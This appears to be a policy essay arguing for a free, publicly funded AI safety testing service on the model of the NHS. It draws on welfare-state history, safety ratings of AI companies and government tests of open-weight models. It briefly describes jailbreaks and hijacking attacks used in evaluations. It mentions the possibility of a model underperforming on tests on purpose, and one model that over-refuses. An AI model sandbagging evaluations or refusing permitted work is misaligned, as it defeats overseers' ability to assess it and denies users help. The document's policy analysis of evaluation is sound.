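# Free public safety testing for every AI developer, on the model of universal health care

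## What is proposed, and what it borrows from the welfare state

AI safety testing means finding out what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how people might misuse it. Companies that build models do much of this testing themselves. A wealthy company can employ its own testers and hire outside ones, while a start-up or university group may be unable to afford either. The safety gap is the difference between well-funded and poorly funded developers in the testing they do, the faults they fix and the safeguards they have in place.

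A public evaluation service would be one way to narrow that gap. In its simplest form, a publicly funded body tests any developer's model on request, free of charge. Its funding comes from taxes or from a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry that does not vary with a firm's use of the service. The idea borrows from universal health care, particularly Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which opened in 1948. Little published work compares AI testing with health care directly, so most of the lessons drawn from health care are inferences.

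Two governments already do something similar on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, known until 2026 as CAISI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which these two bodies found safety problems before a model's release and the developers then fixed them. A public evaluation service would offer every developer the kind of testing that only the makers of leading models now receive.

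### Three ways to arrange a service

States have three main ways of providing something that part of the population cannot afford: means-tested assistance, compulsory social insurance and a universal benefit for citizens. The sociologist Esping-Andersen (1990) drew this distinction in *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State*. He mostly discussed cash benefits such as pensions and sick pay, but the same division fits health care.

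Means-tested relief limits help to people who can show they cannot pay. British hospitals worked partly this way before the NHS. The economist William Beveridge described the arrangement in his 1942 report on social insurance, in the passage that appears as the Socialist Health Association's *Assumption B. Comprehensive Health And Rehabilitation Services*. Patients in a public hospital repaid the cost according to their means, and paid nothing only if they had none. In a private hospital, they usually either belonged to a savings scheme or agreed a sum with the almoner, the hospital officer who looked into patients' finances. Esping-Andersen objects that the benefits of such relief tend to be meagre and carry a stigma, so everyone who can buy the service privately does so.

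Under contributory insurance, people qualify for treatment by having paid in earlier. According to Health Systems Facts, the German health insurance law of 15 June 1883 required industrial workers, skilled craftsmen and other blue-collar workers below an income ceiling to insure themselves, with workers paying two-thirds of the contribution and employers one-third. This split let Chancellor Otto von Bismarck keep the cost off the imperial budget, according to VoxEU's *Bismarck's health insurance and its impact on mortality*.

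Bismarck's health insurance scheme appears to have saved lives. Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung (2017), in *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline*, compared death rates among Prussian blue-collar workers, whom the law covered, with those among public servants, whose access to care did not change. They estimate that insurance cut blue-collar mortality by 8.9 percent between 1884 and the turn of the century, and they find that uninsured family members benefited too. They suspect that advice on hygiene explains much of the decline, since doctors of the time could cure few infections. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. Mortality was lower where the insurance funds spent more on doctors' visits and medication, but it was not linked to spending on sick pay. If the pattern holds for AI, which is an assumption, a testing body might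 do as much good by teaching inexperienced developers as by catching particular faults.

Universal provision requires neither a means test nor a contribution record. The wartime coalition government appointed Beveridge's committee in 1941, and Parliament received its report in November 1942, according to the University of Warwick's *The Beveridge Report*. One of the plan's assumptions, "Assumption B", was a national health service that would treat every citizen "without an economic barrier at any point to delay recourse to it". In the text that the Socialist Health Association reproduces, a sick person's own payment record has no bearing on treatment. Beveridge still wanted part of the social insurance contribution to go towards the service, and he thought people would seek care sooner if they had already paid for it.

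Each arrangement has a possible counterpart in AI testing. The last column below is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | Who pays | Counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-tested relief | People who show that they cannot pay | Taxpayers or charities, plus the users who can afford it | Free tests for developers below a revenue limit, fees for the rest |
| Contributory insurance | People who have paid in | Members and their employers | Tests for developers who belong to a shared fund |
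| Universal provision | Everyone in a defined group | The public or an industry, collectively | Free tests for every developer, from a two-person start-up to the largest laboratory |

Esping-Andersen observed that when a universal benefit is modest, prosperous people top it up privately, until the poor rely on the state and everyone else relies on the market. He cited Canada and the United Kingdom as examples. AI testing could split the same way, with large developers running deep tests of their own and small ones relying on a basic public check. Unless the public tests were nearly as good as the private ones, the safety gap would remain even though every developer had the same entitlement.

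### The founding principles of the NHS

Section 1 of the *National Health Service Act, 1946* required the Minister of Health to promote a "comprehensive health service" for the people of England and Wales. "Comprehensive" referred to the range of care. The service was to cover prevention and diagnosis as well as treatment, and later sections of the Act dealt with hospitals, specialists, family doctors, dentists, midwives, home nurses and ambulances.

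The same section made services free of charge, except where the Act expressly allowed a charge. Patients could pay for a single room that no patient needed on medical grounds, or pay extra for a more expensive appliance than the standard one. Local authorities could charge for domestic help but had to consider what the household could afford, so the universal service kept a means test for this kind of help. "Free at the point of use" has always meant that people pay nothing when they receive ordinary care, which is paid for in some other way.

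The health service's openness to all is clearest in the government's leaflets for the public. *The New National Health Service* (1948), a Ministry of Health leaflet for British households, explained that everyone, "rich or poor, man, woman or child", could use any part of the service, with no insurance qualifications. It added that the service was not a "charity", because readers were all paying for it, mainly as taxpayers. A second leaflet, held by The National Archives as *National Health Service leaflet, May 1948* (1948), separated the right to treatment from the weekly National Insurance payment, which mainly bought cash benefits.

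The Ministry of Health acknowledged that entitling people to care did not create the capacity to provide it. Britain had too few dentists for a full service, so expectant and nursing mothers and young children would have priority. The first supply of hearing aids would also fall short of demand. The present-day NHS principle for such shortages is that access depends on clinical need, not ability to pay. A testing body would need a similar criterion, and the obvious candidate is the harm a model could do.

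### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. For example, an imaginary start-up plans to release a chat model that can write and run code. The evaluators want to know whether someone without training could use the model to break into a small business's computers. They set up fifty practice machines with no internet connection, each with a known security flaw and a hidden file that only a successful intruder could read. The model gets a command line and a fixed number of attempts per machine. The evaluators ask the start-up for a version without the usual refusals, because a refusal would not show how skilled the model is. They also word the task in several ways so that one unclear instruction does not lower the score. A program then checks which hidden files the model has read.

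Suppose the new model reads thirty of the fifty, while an older public model reads five. The new model is much more capable, so the evaluators next test whether customers could use that ability. They give the same requests to the version the start-up intends to release, disguised as homework or part of a novel, and count how often it helps. If it helps twenty times out of a hundred, the start-up can retrain it or add a filter. The evaluators then try new disguises, because a repair that only blocks the old wording gives little protection.

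Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the model may lack the skill or the evaluators may have failed to draw it out. Brundage and colleagues also raise the possibility that a capable system performs badly on purpose. The testers' level of access affects how well they can interpret a low score. With black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs, whereas white-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings.

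An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices, and may include evaluations. The start-up's auditor would check whether the version tested was the version sold, whether anyone left out bad results, who had the authority to delay the launch, and how well the company protects the model from theft. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lower levels take much of what the company tells them on trust, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception, which nobody can yet do. Each level costs more than the last, and a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the system. A promise of free testing is therefore vague until the provider decides how deep the tests go and how often to repeat them.

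Developers evaluate their own models at their own expense. Outside assessors mostly work from public information and publicly available products. When they get more access, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms rarely become public, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A developer who commissions an audit generally pays for it, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. AISI and CAISI test models at taxpayers' expense.

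Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, rather than a universal public service, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. Their scheme covers frontier developers, whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and largely sets aside open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It therefore leaves out many of the small developers that a universal service would be meant to help. One of their arguments still supports wider coverage. If only some companies bear the cost of audits, the responsible ones are at a disadvantage and the public remains exposed to the companies with the weakest safety practices.

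### What kind of good a safety test is

Economists recognise several reasons for a government to pay for something, and some apply to AI testing better than others. One reason is that the thing is a public good, which means that it is available to everyone and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give the eradication of a disease as an example. Markets supply too little of such goods because each party can wait for somebody else to pay. Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety has this problem because a company pays for its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

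An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as when smoke from a power station harms neighbours who neither bought nor sold the electricity. A merit good is something that, in the government's judgement, people would use less of than is good for them. Free school meals are a standard example of a merit good, a term the economist Richard Musgrave introduced in the 1950s.

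A published test method is close to a public good. Once the evaluators in the example above release their fifty tasks and scoring program, any number of developers can use them at once. The fit is imperfect because a developer can spoil the test by training a model on the published tasks until it passes, and because detailed tasks about hacking or weapons may be useful to attackers.

A test of one firm's model, by contrast, is a private service in economic terms, because evaluators who spend a month on one model cannot spend that month on another, and they can turn a developer away. The developer benefits directly, and Brundage and colleagues mention avoiding costly incidents and reassuring customers. Users and bystanders also benefit without paying, and this externality is the main argument for publicly funding individual tests. The merit-good argument gives some further support, since a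 close-knit team may talk itself out of its doubts and underrate an outside review.

The public-good argument is a good reason to give test methods away to everyone. The externality argument is a good reason to make sure that testing happens, but a government could do that with a subsidy or a legal duty, and neither requires free tests for companies that could easily pay. Any case for testing the richest laboratories' systems for free has to rest on something else, such as the weaknesses of means-testing.

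### Developers are not patients

The comparison between developers and patients is weak in several places. Patients have a claim to NHS care because they are ill, and they mostly did not choose to be. A developer is usually a firm that chose to build its model and hopes to profit from it. If public testing covers a cost the firm created, the public is paying for part of a commercial product.

Developers can also refuse testing, and they have more reason to refuse than patients do. According to The National Archives' *The Beveridge Report*, 95% of the population had registered with the NHS before it opened. A company, however, may fear that a bad result will delay a launch, unsettle its investors or turn up in a lawsuit. Patients normally have more reason to see a doctor when they feel worse, but the companies with the worst models would have the most to fear from testing. Take-up, the share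 of those entitled who use a service, could therefore be lowest where the risk is highest, though this is conjecture.

The largest difference from health care is that AI testing mostly protects third parties. A patient who declines treatment usually bears most of the consequences, but when a developer declines a test, much of the risk stays with users and strangers, who, as Brundage and colleagues point out, can do little to scrutinise or contest it. In 1948 the Ministry of Health assured patients that their dealings with the doctor would stay "personal and confidential", but giving developers the same assurance would hide the findings from the people at risk. Another difference is that a hospital treats what it diagnoses, while evaluators can only report a fault and leave the developer to repair it.

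### Closer parallels in public health

Inspection and vaccination resemble AI testing more than hospital care does, because both protect people besides the one who receives the service. Britain had a free public testing body for decades. Section 17 of the 1946 Act allowed the Minister to provide laboratories to control the spread of infectious disease, and the Public Health Laboratory Service, originally a wartime emergency measure, became permanent. By about the mid-1980s it had 52 regional and area laboratories across England and Wales, whose staff tested water, milk and other foods and investigated outbreaks.

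The terms of that service fit the proposal less well than its purpose does. The Public Health Laboratory Service's *PHLS functions, objectives and activities* explains that there was normally no charge for examining a specimen. However, the food and water samples came mainly from environmental health officers acting for local authorities. Laboratory staff would advise manufacturers but did not ordinarily carry out routine tests for commercial organisations. Free testing for local authorities also had limits. Hansard's *HC Deb 13 March 1991 vol 187 c523W* (1991) records a minister telling Parliament that Welsh laboratories analysed a limited number of food samples free for local authorities, and that there were plans to charge for work above an agreed minimum. A public evaluation service that tested models free at a developer's own request would therefore go further than this precedent. The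 laboratories are a better precedent for a scheme in which a public authority picks the models and sends them in for testing.

Vaccination is nearer to the proposal, because it benefits both the people who accept it and those they might have infected. The *National Health Service Act, 1946* required every local health authority to arrange vaccination against smallpox and immunisation against diphtheria, and it allowed the Minister to supply vaccines free to authorities and doctors. The same section ended the Vaccination Acts of 1867 to 1907, under which parents had faced penalties for failing to vaccinate their infants, so a free offer replaced a legal duty. Bauernschuster and colleagues note that Germany, by contrast, made smallpox vaccination compulsory for all children under a law of 1874, even though the practice was already widespread in Prussia without a mandate. A free AI test would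 follow the British approach of 1946, so its protection of outsiders would depend on how many developers accepted it.

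## Measuring how unequal safety testing is, and finding the cause

A government that wants to narrow the safety gap needs to know its size and cause. Free tests help developers who would test their models but cannot afford to. They do much less for developers who would rather not see the results, or who know about a fault but have nobody to fix it.

To measure the inequality well, researchers would first list developers, from the largest companies to start-ups and university groups, before looking at anyone's safety work. For each developer, they would record which tests took place before the latest release, who ran them, how long the testers had and how much of the model they could see. They would also run one identical test on every model, since a company can test a great deal and still sell a badly protected product, and record how long reported faults went unfixed. They would then compare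 the results with each developer's income and the capability of its models. A small translation model needs far less testing than one that can break into computers, so part of the inequality may be harmless. Published ratings already provide some of this information, but almost all of it is about large companies.

### What the ratings measure

The most detailed recent rating is the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected company documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent a 35-question survey to nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators across six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and could weight the indicators freely. The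 overall score is the average of the six area grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment grade | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | AISI |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | Five organisations, including AISI and CAISI |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | Three private organisations |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | Eight private organisations |
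| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | None commissioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | No public mention |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | Not specified |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | No public mention |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | No public mention |

"Risk assessment", the area closest to testing, covers a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside testers and its rewards for people who report faults. Even the leaders earned a C+. For the model the experts graded, none of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial, which is a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at something dangerous. None reported hiring an independent expert to check its own safety evaluations. The companies therefore range from partial testing to almost none.

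A serious weakness of the grades, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges, is that a company that tests in private can look the same as one that does not test. The four companies that did not answer the survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also have the four lowest grades. Some indicators have little to do with testing, such as whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed, and the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 means nothing. For a public evaluation service, the biggest limitation is that the index selects companies mainly for having highly capable models, which leaves out the start-ups and university groups that free testing is supposed to help.

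SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates the published safety frameworks in which companies set out which dangers they will look for and how they will respond. It updated its ratings in July 2026. For one of the index's six areas, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though its own experts did the grading. The ratings are therefore not an independent check on the index. Frameworks also describe what companies promise to do, not the results of tests, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published one.

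Other comparisons from 2026 examine the models themselves, and suggest that the gap extends beyond paperwork to the products. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held under the same attacks that defeated those on Google's and xAI's. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (December 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

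However, a developer with poor testing can still have good safeguards. The index also lists scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One of them, Stanford's AIR-Bench, contains 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the highest score of the eight models with results, at 0.94, compared with 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.77 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 had the highest score on a second Stanford benchmark. Yet both Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment.

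Z.ai's result may partly reflect that its model, GLM-5.1, refuses too much. On a test of how well models balance helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 0.46, while every other model scored at least 0.75. Even so, counting the tests a company reports is a poor substitute for testing its product.

### Who lets outsiders test

In an appendix to their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues described which developers used outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with private evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind also used outside evaluators but disclosed less about them. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which a third party had tested a Chinese system before its release. They listed obstacles including data laws that restrict foreign auditors' access, language and cultural differences, and political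 rivalry.

Some of this had changed by the summer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta used eight outside organisations to test its Muse Spark model, and Google DeepMind named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The record of Chinese developers looks much the same as before. Z.ai confirmed in its survey response that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, whereas previously there had only been no evidence of any. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have still disclosed nothing about outside testing.

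The American government has also become more involved. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed. In December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Both steps concern the makers of leading models, so they may well increase total testing while widening the gap between those companies and everyone else.

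A model described as "tested by outsiders" may also have had very little testing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that no evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks before release. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators sometimes get only days, and that they have a fraction of developers' computing power and staff. Evaluators also choose whom to test, based on the risk they expect and how much they hope to learn, so a small developer may have no outside tests simply because no evaluator was interested.

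### What governments found in open-weight models

Testers can evaluate an open-weight model even when its developer stays silent, because they can download it without asking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one such test by the American evaluator CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), which ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. Z.ai had released the weights on 16 June, and CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at that date. Its overall ability matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about four months old. These results are consistent with AISI's finding that leading open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months.

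GLM-5.2 reached a level of hacking ability that Anthropic had reached only that February, yet Z.ai published no results of its own on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A model with this level of ability needs testing, whoever built it. Light testing might be proportionate if Z.ai's models were years behind, but the short lag helps to rule out that innocent explanation for the testing gap.

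CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved building attacks on software and stated no bad intent. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. It did well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides text in an email or document to take over a model working on a user's behalf. No publicly known attack of this kind succeeded against it. A benchmark of obviously harmful requests, like the one on which Z.ai's previous model came top, would not have revealed the weakness with practical tasks.

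AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The trade site TechInformed reported that in 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network, but this does not show how reliably it can do so.

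CAISI noted that the estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on only those 41 tasks. For the ability tests, the evaluators turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer could do with those models. They also ran GLM-5.2 themselves instead of using Z.ai's online service, which might behave differently. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, which is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat the work. The joint British tests help, and so does a private evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which also used a self-hosted copy and found strong technical skill.

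Testing a published model also comes too late to prevent its release. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American centre, released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after the model came out. By late November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), Moonshot had released the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. An outside test of a downloaded model can measure the developer's safeguards and warn the public, but it cannot show what the developer tested in private or recall the copies people already have.

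### Four possible causes

A developer may do little safety work because it is short of money, does not want to, lacks knowledge that only specialists or governments have, or has too few engineers to fix the faults testers find. A small pilot of free testing could help separate these causes more directly than the existing evidence does. A developer short of money should accept the tests and act on them, while an unwilling one would refuse even free tests. One without the right knowledge would learn about dangers it had not known to look for, and one with too few engineers would accept the tests but leave the faults in place.

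Some rich developers have poor ratings, which is the main evidence that money isn't the whole explanation. xAI is part of SpaceX, and Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies, yet neither has disclosed any outside testing before release. Google could pay for almost any safeguard, but its model still failed FAR.AI's test. Meta's grade in the index rose from D to D+ between the winter and summer editions, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. Meta was already rich in the winter, so a change in priorities is a likelier explanation than a change in budget, although an improvement of one step could also be noise.

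Small developers with good ratings would be equally useful evidence, but the index contains none. Z.ai is the closest, with 2025 revenue that CAISI put at $105 million, modest for this industry, and a score about the same as Alibaba Cloud's and higher than xAI's. But its stock market value was about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could surely have afforded an outside test. We can learn almost nothing from its case about a start-up with ten employees and enough money for one more year. The money explanation is still plausible for such firms, but this evidence doesn't test it.

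The clearest sign that a developer lacks the will to test for safety is an existing programme that leaves safety out. xAI pays outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting serious security flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute, but its rules exclude the behaviour of its models. Including harmful behaviour would cost something, but xAI already has the website, the payment system and the staff who read reports. Anthropic ran human uplift trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. That decision could have been reasonable, since Anthropic judged the two models roughly similar in several dangerous areas.

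A company's willingness to be careful also depends on its rivals. The index's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers, and that some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. A company may want to be careful but fear being the only one. Free testing would remove its testing bill but not what it loses by launching late. A legal duty on every company would address that fear more directly.

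Low ratings do not always mean a developer is unwilling, though. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of China's developers largely to the country's regulatory environment, where companies tend to follow government guidance and publish less about their own plans. Its experts criticised this as passivity. A Chinese manager might reasonably answer that the government should set the rules.

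**Knowledge.** Some tests require expertise that even rich companies do not have in-house. OpenAI used SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking, and both governments' institutes, CAISI and AISI. It also gave AISI non-public information about how its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues note that governments often specialise in risks where they have security expertise. CAISI keeps its biology questions private, so a developer cannot run that test itself. I infer that governments may also know things about real weapons and attackers that no company could lawfully buy. If so, a public body has something to offer even the richest laboratories, which is a reason for it to test their models but does not settle whether they should pay.

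The problem is more ordinary at a small developer, where engineers may not know which dangers apply to their model or how to interpret a low score. Published methods and some advice could help them a lot.

**Staff to repair faults.** This cause has the thinnest evidence, because companies seldom publish how long they take to fix unsafe behaviour. xAI reports that it usually resolves ordinary security flaws in about three weeks. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI offer rewards for jailbreaks but give no timetable for fixing them, and that Google promises only to fix bugs in a "sensible timeframe". The index's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI has the financial backing to hire one, so its shortage of staff looks like a result of its priorities.

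A staff shortage at a start-up would be more genuine. If free testing gave two engineers a list of twenty faults a week before launch, they might fix three and release the model anyway. Brundage and colleagues also worry that small start-ups might give up on launching a product if they can't cope with even a light audit. If lack of staff is the main cause, most of the public money should go towards helping developers fix faults.

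### Sorting five developers

The table uses five developers, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Z.ai, to show how far the public record can settle the question of money. Comparable figures for their safety budgets are not public, so as a crude rule the table counts a developer as rich if a large established business backs it. The testing information comes from the index.

| | Named outside testers before release | No known outside testers before release |
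|---|---|---|
| Large established business behind it | Google DeepMind, Meta | Alibaba Cloud, xAI |
| No such business | | Z.ai |

Alibaba Cloud and xAI, two rich developers in the right-hand column, show that money does not guarantee outside testing. One clear exception is enough to show this, so the conclusion does not need a large sample. But it assumes that developers who disclosed no outside tests had none. If both companies commissioned tests without disclosing them, the table would fit the money explanation perfectly.

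The table cannot show whether a lack of money prevents testing. Two of the five developers have named testers and three do not, so even if money made no difference, the poorest would have a three-in-five chance of being untested. The pattern also depends on which companies are included. If OpenAI and Anthropic replaced Alibaba Cloud and xAI, every well-funded developer in the table would have outside testers, and money would appear to determine who gets tested.

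Across all nine companies in the index, there is a clearer pattern by nationality. Four of the five American-owned developers have named outside testers, and none of the four Chinese and French ones has. If ownership made no difference, the chance of all four tested companies being American-owned would be 5 in 126, or about 4 percent. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after looking at the data and the nine companies are not a random sample. One plausible explanation is that developers outside the United States and Britain may lack a trusted tester nearby, a problem that money alone would not solve. According to Brundage and colleagues, the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of private testing organisations, are all based in those two countries.

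The empty cell in the table matters most for a free service. Filling it would take evidence on whether any developers with little money get outside tests, how they manage it, and what stops the others. Researchers could survey a few hundred start-ups and university groups about which tests they skipped before their last release and why. The answers would be partly self-serving, since lack of money is a more acceptable reason than not wanting to know the results. The researchers should therefore also offer a free test to a random subset of the groups and record who accepts.

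## Deciding who is served free and which tests they receive

A public evaluation service must decide who may apply and what testing they will get. No plausible budget would cover months of expert work for every developer in the world. A short questionnaire for everyone would be affordable but would find very few safety problems.

### Whether to include developers who can pay

The British social-policy scholar Richard Titmuss argued in *Commitment to Welfare* (1968) that separate services for poor people tend to become poor services. When people with money and influence go elsewhere, few of them notice when a service gets worse. A testing body that served only start-ups could decline similarly. Its staff would rarely see a leading model, so their methods would fall behind, and the best specialists would prefer to work elsewhere. This is an inference from welfare services, and nobody has tried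 running such a body.

*The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (Palme and Korpi, 1998) uses data to argue that countries which aim their benefits most narrowly at the poor do least to reduce poverty and inequality. The paper's explanation is that the welfare budget is not fixed. Middle-class voters will pay for a system that also serves them. If benefits go only to the poor, the middle class sides with the rich to keep taxes down, and the poor receive a larger share of a smaller budget.

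Gugushvili and Laenen (2021), in *Two decades after Korpi and Palme’s “paradox of redistribution”*, describe how the two scholars tested this. Most of the analysis compared 11 affluent democracies, using household income data from 1985. Palme and Korpi measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), and they calculated redistribution as:

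(Gini before taxes and benefits − Gini after them) ÷ Gini before them

If taxes and benefits lower a country's Gini from 0.45 to 0.30, redistribution is one third. Countries with bigger social budgets redistributed much more. Countries that relied more on means tests redistributed less, although this correlation was weaker. Simple correlations across 11 countries cannot separate the effect of a welfare state's design from the effects of other differences between countries such as Sweden and the United States. Palme and Korpi also lacked the data to test the first steps of their explanation, in which universal benefits build a coalition of voters and the coalition enlarges the budget.

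Palme and Korpi count "equal public transfers to all" as a mistake alongside targeting, a point that people who cite the paradox in favour of universal services often miss. The countries that did best supported people on low incomes and also paid earnings-related benefits generous enough that the middle class had little need of private insurance. Like Esping-Andersen's point about modest universal benefits, this implies that a basic check for every developer would probably not keep the largest laboratories inside a public service.

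Kenworthy (2011), whose work Gugushvili and Laenen review, found that the strong link of 1985 gradually weakened and had disappeared by 2005. Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2013) extended the test to 25 rich countries and found either no link between targeting and redistribution or a very weak one in the opposite direction, depending on how they measured redistribution. According to a summary of this research, *Benefits targeting ‘weakly linked’ to redistribution*, targeting tended, if anything, to go with more redistribution, especially where governments spent heavily.

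Other researchers accept the original argument but think it was measured wrongly. Noël and Jacques call it "theoretically sound, but inadequately operationalized", and found that more universal systems had higher social spending in 20 rich countries between 2000 and 2011. Brady and Bostic (2015) treated universalism and targeting as separate qualities that a country can have at the same time, and found that both were associated with more generous spending.

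The evidence is weakest for the part about coalitions. According to Gugushvili and Laenen, nearly every study has found similar class divisions in opinion across types of welfare state. Universal systems seem to win more public support for redistribution, but this may be because more people use them or because they provoke fewer arguments about who deserves help. Robert Greenstein, an American advocate of targeting, showed that most targeted programmes fared better under the Reagan administration's budget cuts than universal ones such as unemployment insurance. He concluded that targeted programmes can keep their support if they serve groups that voters consider deserving.

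Greenstein's point counts against universal AI testing. Voters may well think that a university group deserves free help and that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars does not. The coalition argument also applies poorly to AI testing, because a few large laboratories are not a large group of voters like the middle class. They could lobby for the service's budget, but could equally lobby to weaken its tests.

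The most obvious objection to including wealthy developers is cost. Suppose a hypothetical service has £10 million a year and a deep test costs £500,000. If three wealthy laboratories each submit four models, they use £6 million, leaving £4 million for everyone who cannot buy tests elsewhere. Some of that £6 million may also replace tests the laboratories would have bought anyway, an effect known as crowding out. An industry levy would make rich developers pay collectively while keeping each test free, but the testers' time would still be limited.

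Even without the paradox, there are two good reasons to include rich developers. First, their models are usually the most capable and have the most users, so outsiders have the most to gain from testing them. Second, a means test for companies is easy to get wrong. Z.ai has modest revenue but a very high stock market value, so it could qualify under a limit on revenue but not under one on market value. A developer could also move a model into a small subsidiary to qualify. On balance, access should be universal, with some way of stopping the largest firms from using up the service.

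### More help where the need is greater

Health policy has a well-known compromise between universal and targeted provision. *Fair Society, Healthy Lives*, the 2010 report of the Marmot Review, led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, pointed out that health in England worsens gradually all the way down the social scale. A programme for the very poorest therefore misses most of the people whose health suffers from inequality. The report recommended helping everyone, but giving more help to the more disadvantaged, and called this "proportionate universalism". Health visiting in England works roughly this way. Every family with a new baby gets a set of standard visits, and families in difficulty get more.

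Gugushvili and Laenen recount that the American sociologist Theda Skocpol had made a similar proposal in 1991 under the name "targeting within universalism". Kenworthy similarly suggested that Denmark could target more of its benefits without losing public support because it had built large universal programmes first.

In AI testing, "need" could mean the danger of a model or its developer's lack of staff and money, and developers often have one kind of need without the other. A frontier laboratory may have a very dangerous model but need no help to run a test. A four-person start-up may have a fairly harmless model and nobody who knows how to test it. A single scale of need would therefore misdirect resources. It would be better to base the depth of the tests on the model's danger, and the amount of practical help on the developer's lack of staff and money. Experts would spend several weeks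 attacking the frontier laboratory's model, but the laboratory would get no practical help. The start-up would get a short automated test and an engineer to set it up, explain the results and suggest repairs.

### Four hard cases

**Foreign developers.** NHS hospitals in England charge most overseas visitors for planned treatment, but they treat tuberculosis and many other infectious diseases free, because an untreated patient may infect other people. A foreign company's model is closer to the infectious case, since people in Britain can download it within minutes of its release. The service should therefore accept any developer whose model people in the funding country can use, wherever the company is registered. But a detailed account of how to make a model attack a power grid could help a hostile government, so the service might give some foreign developers only a summary of the fault.

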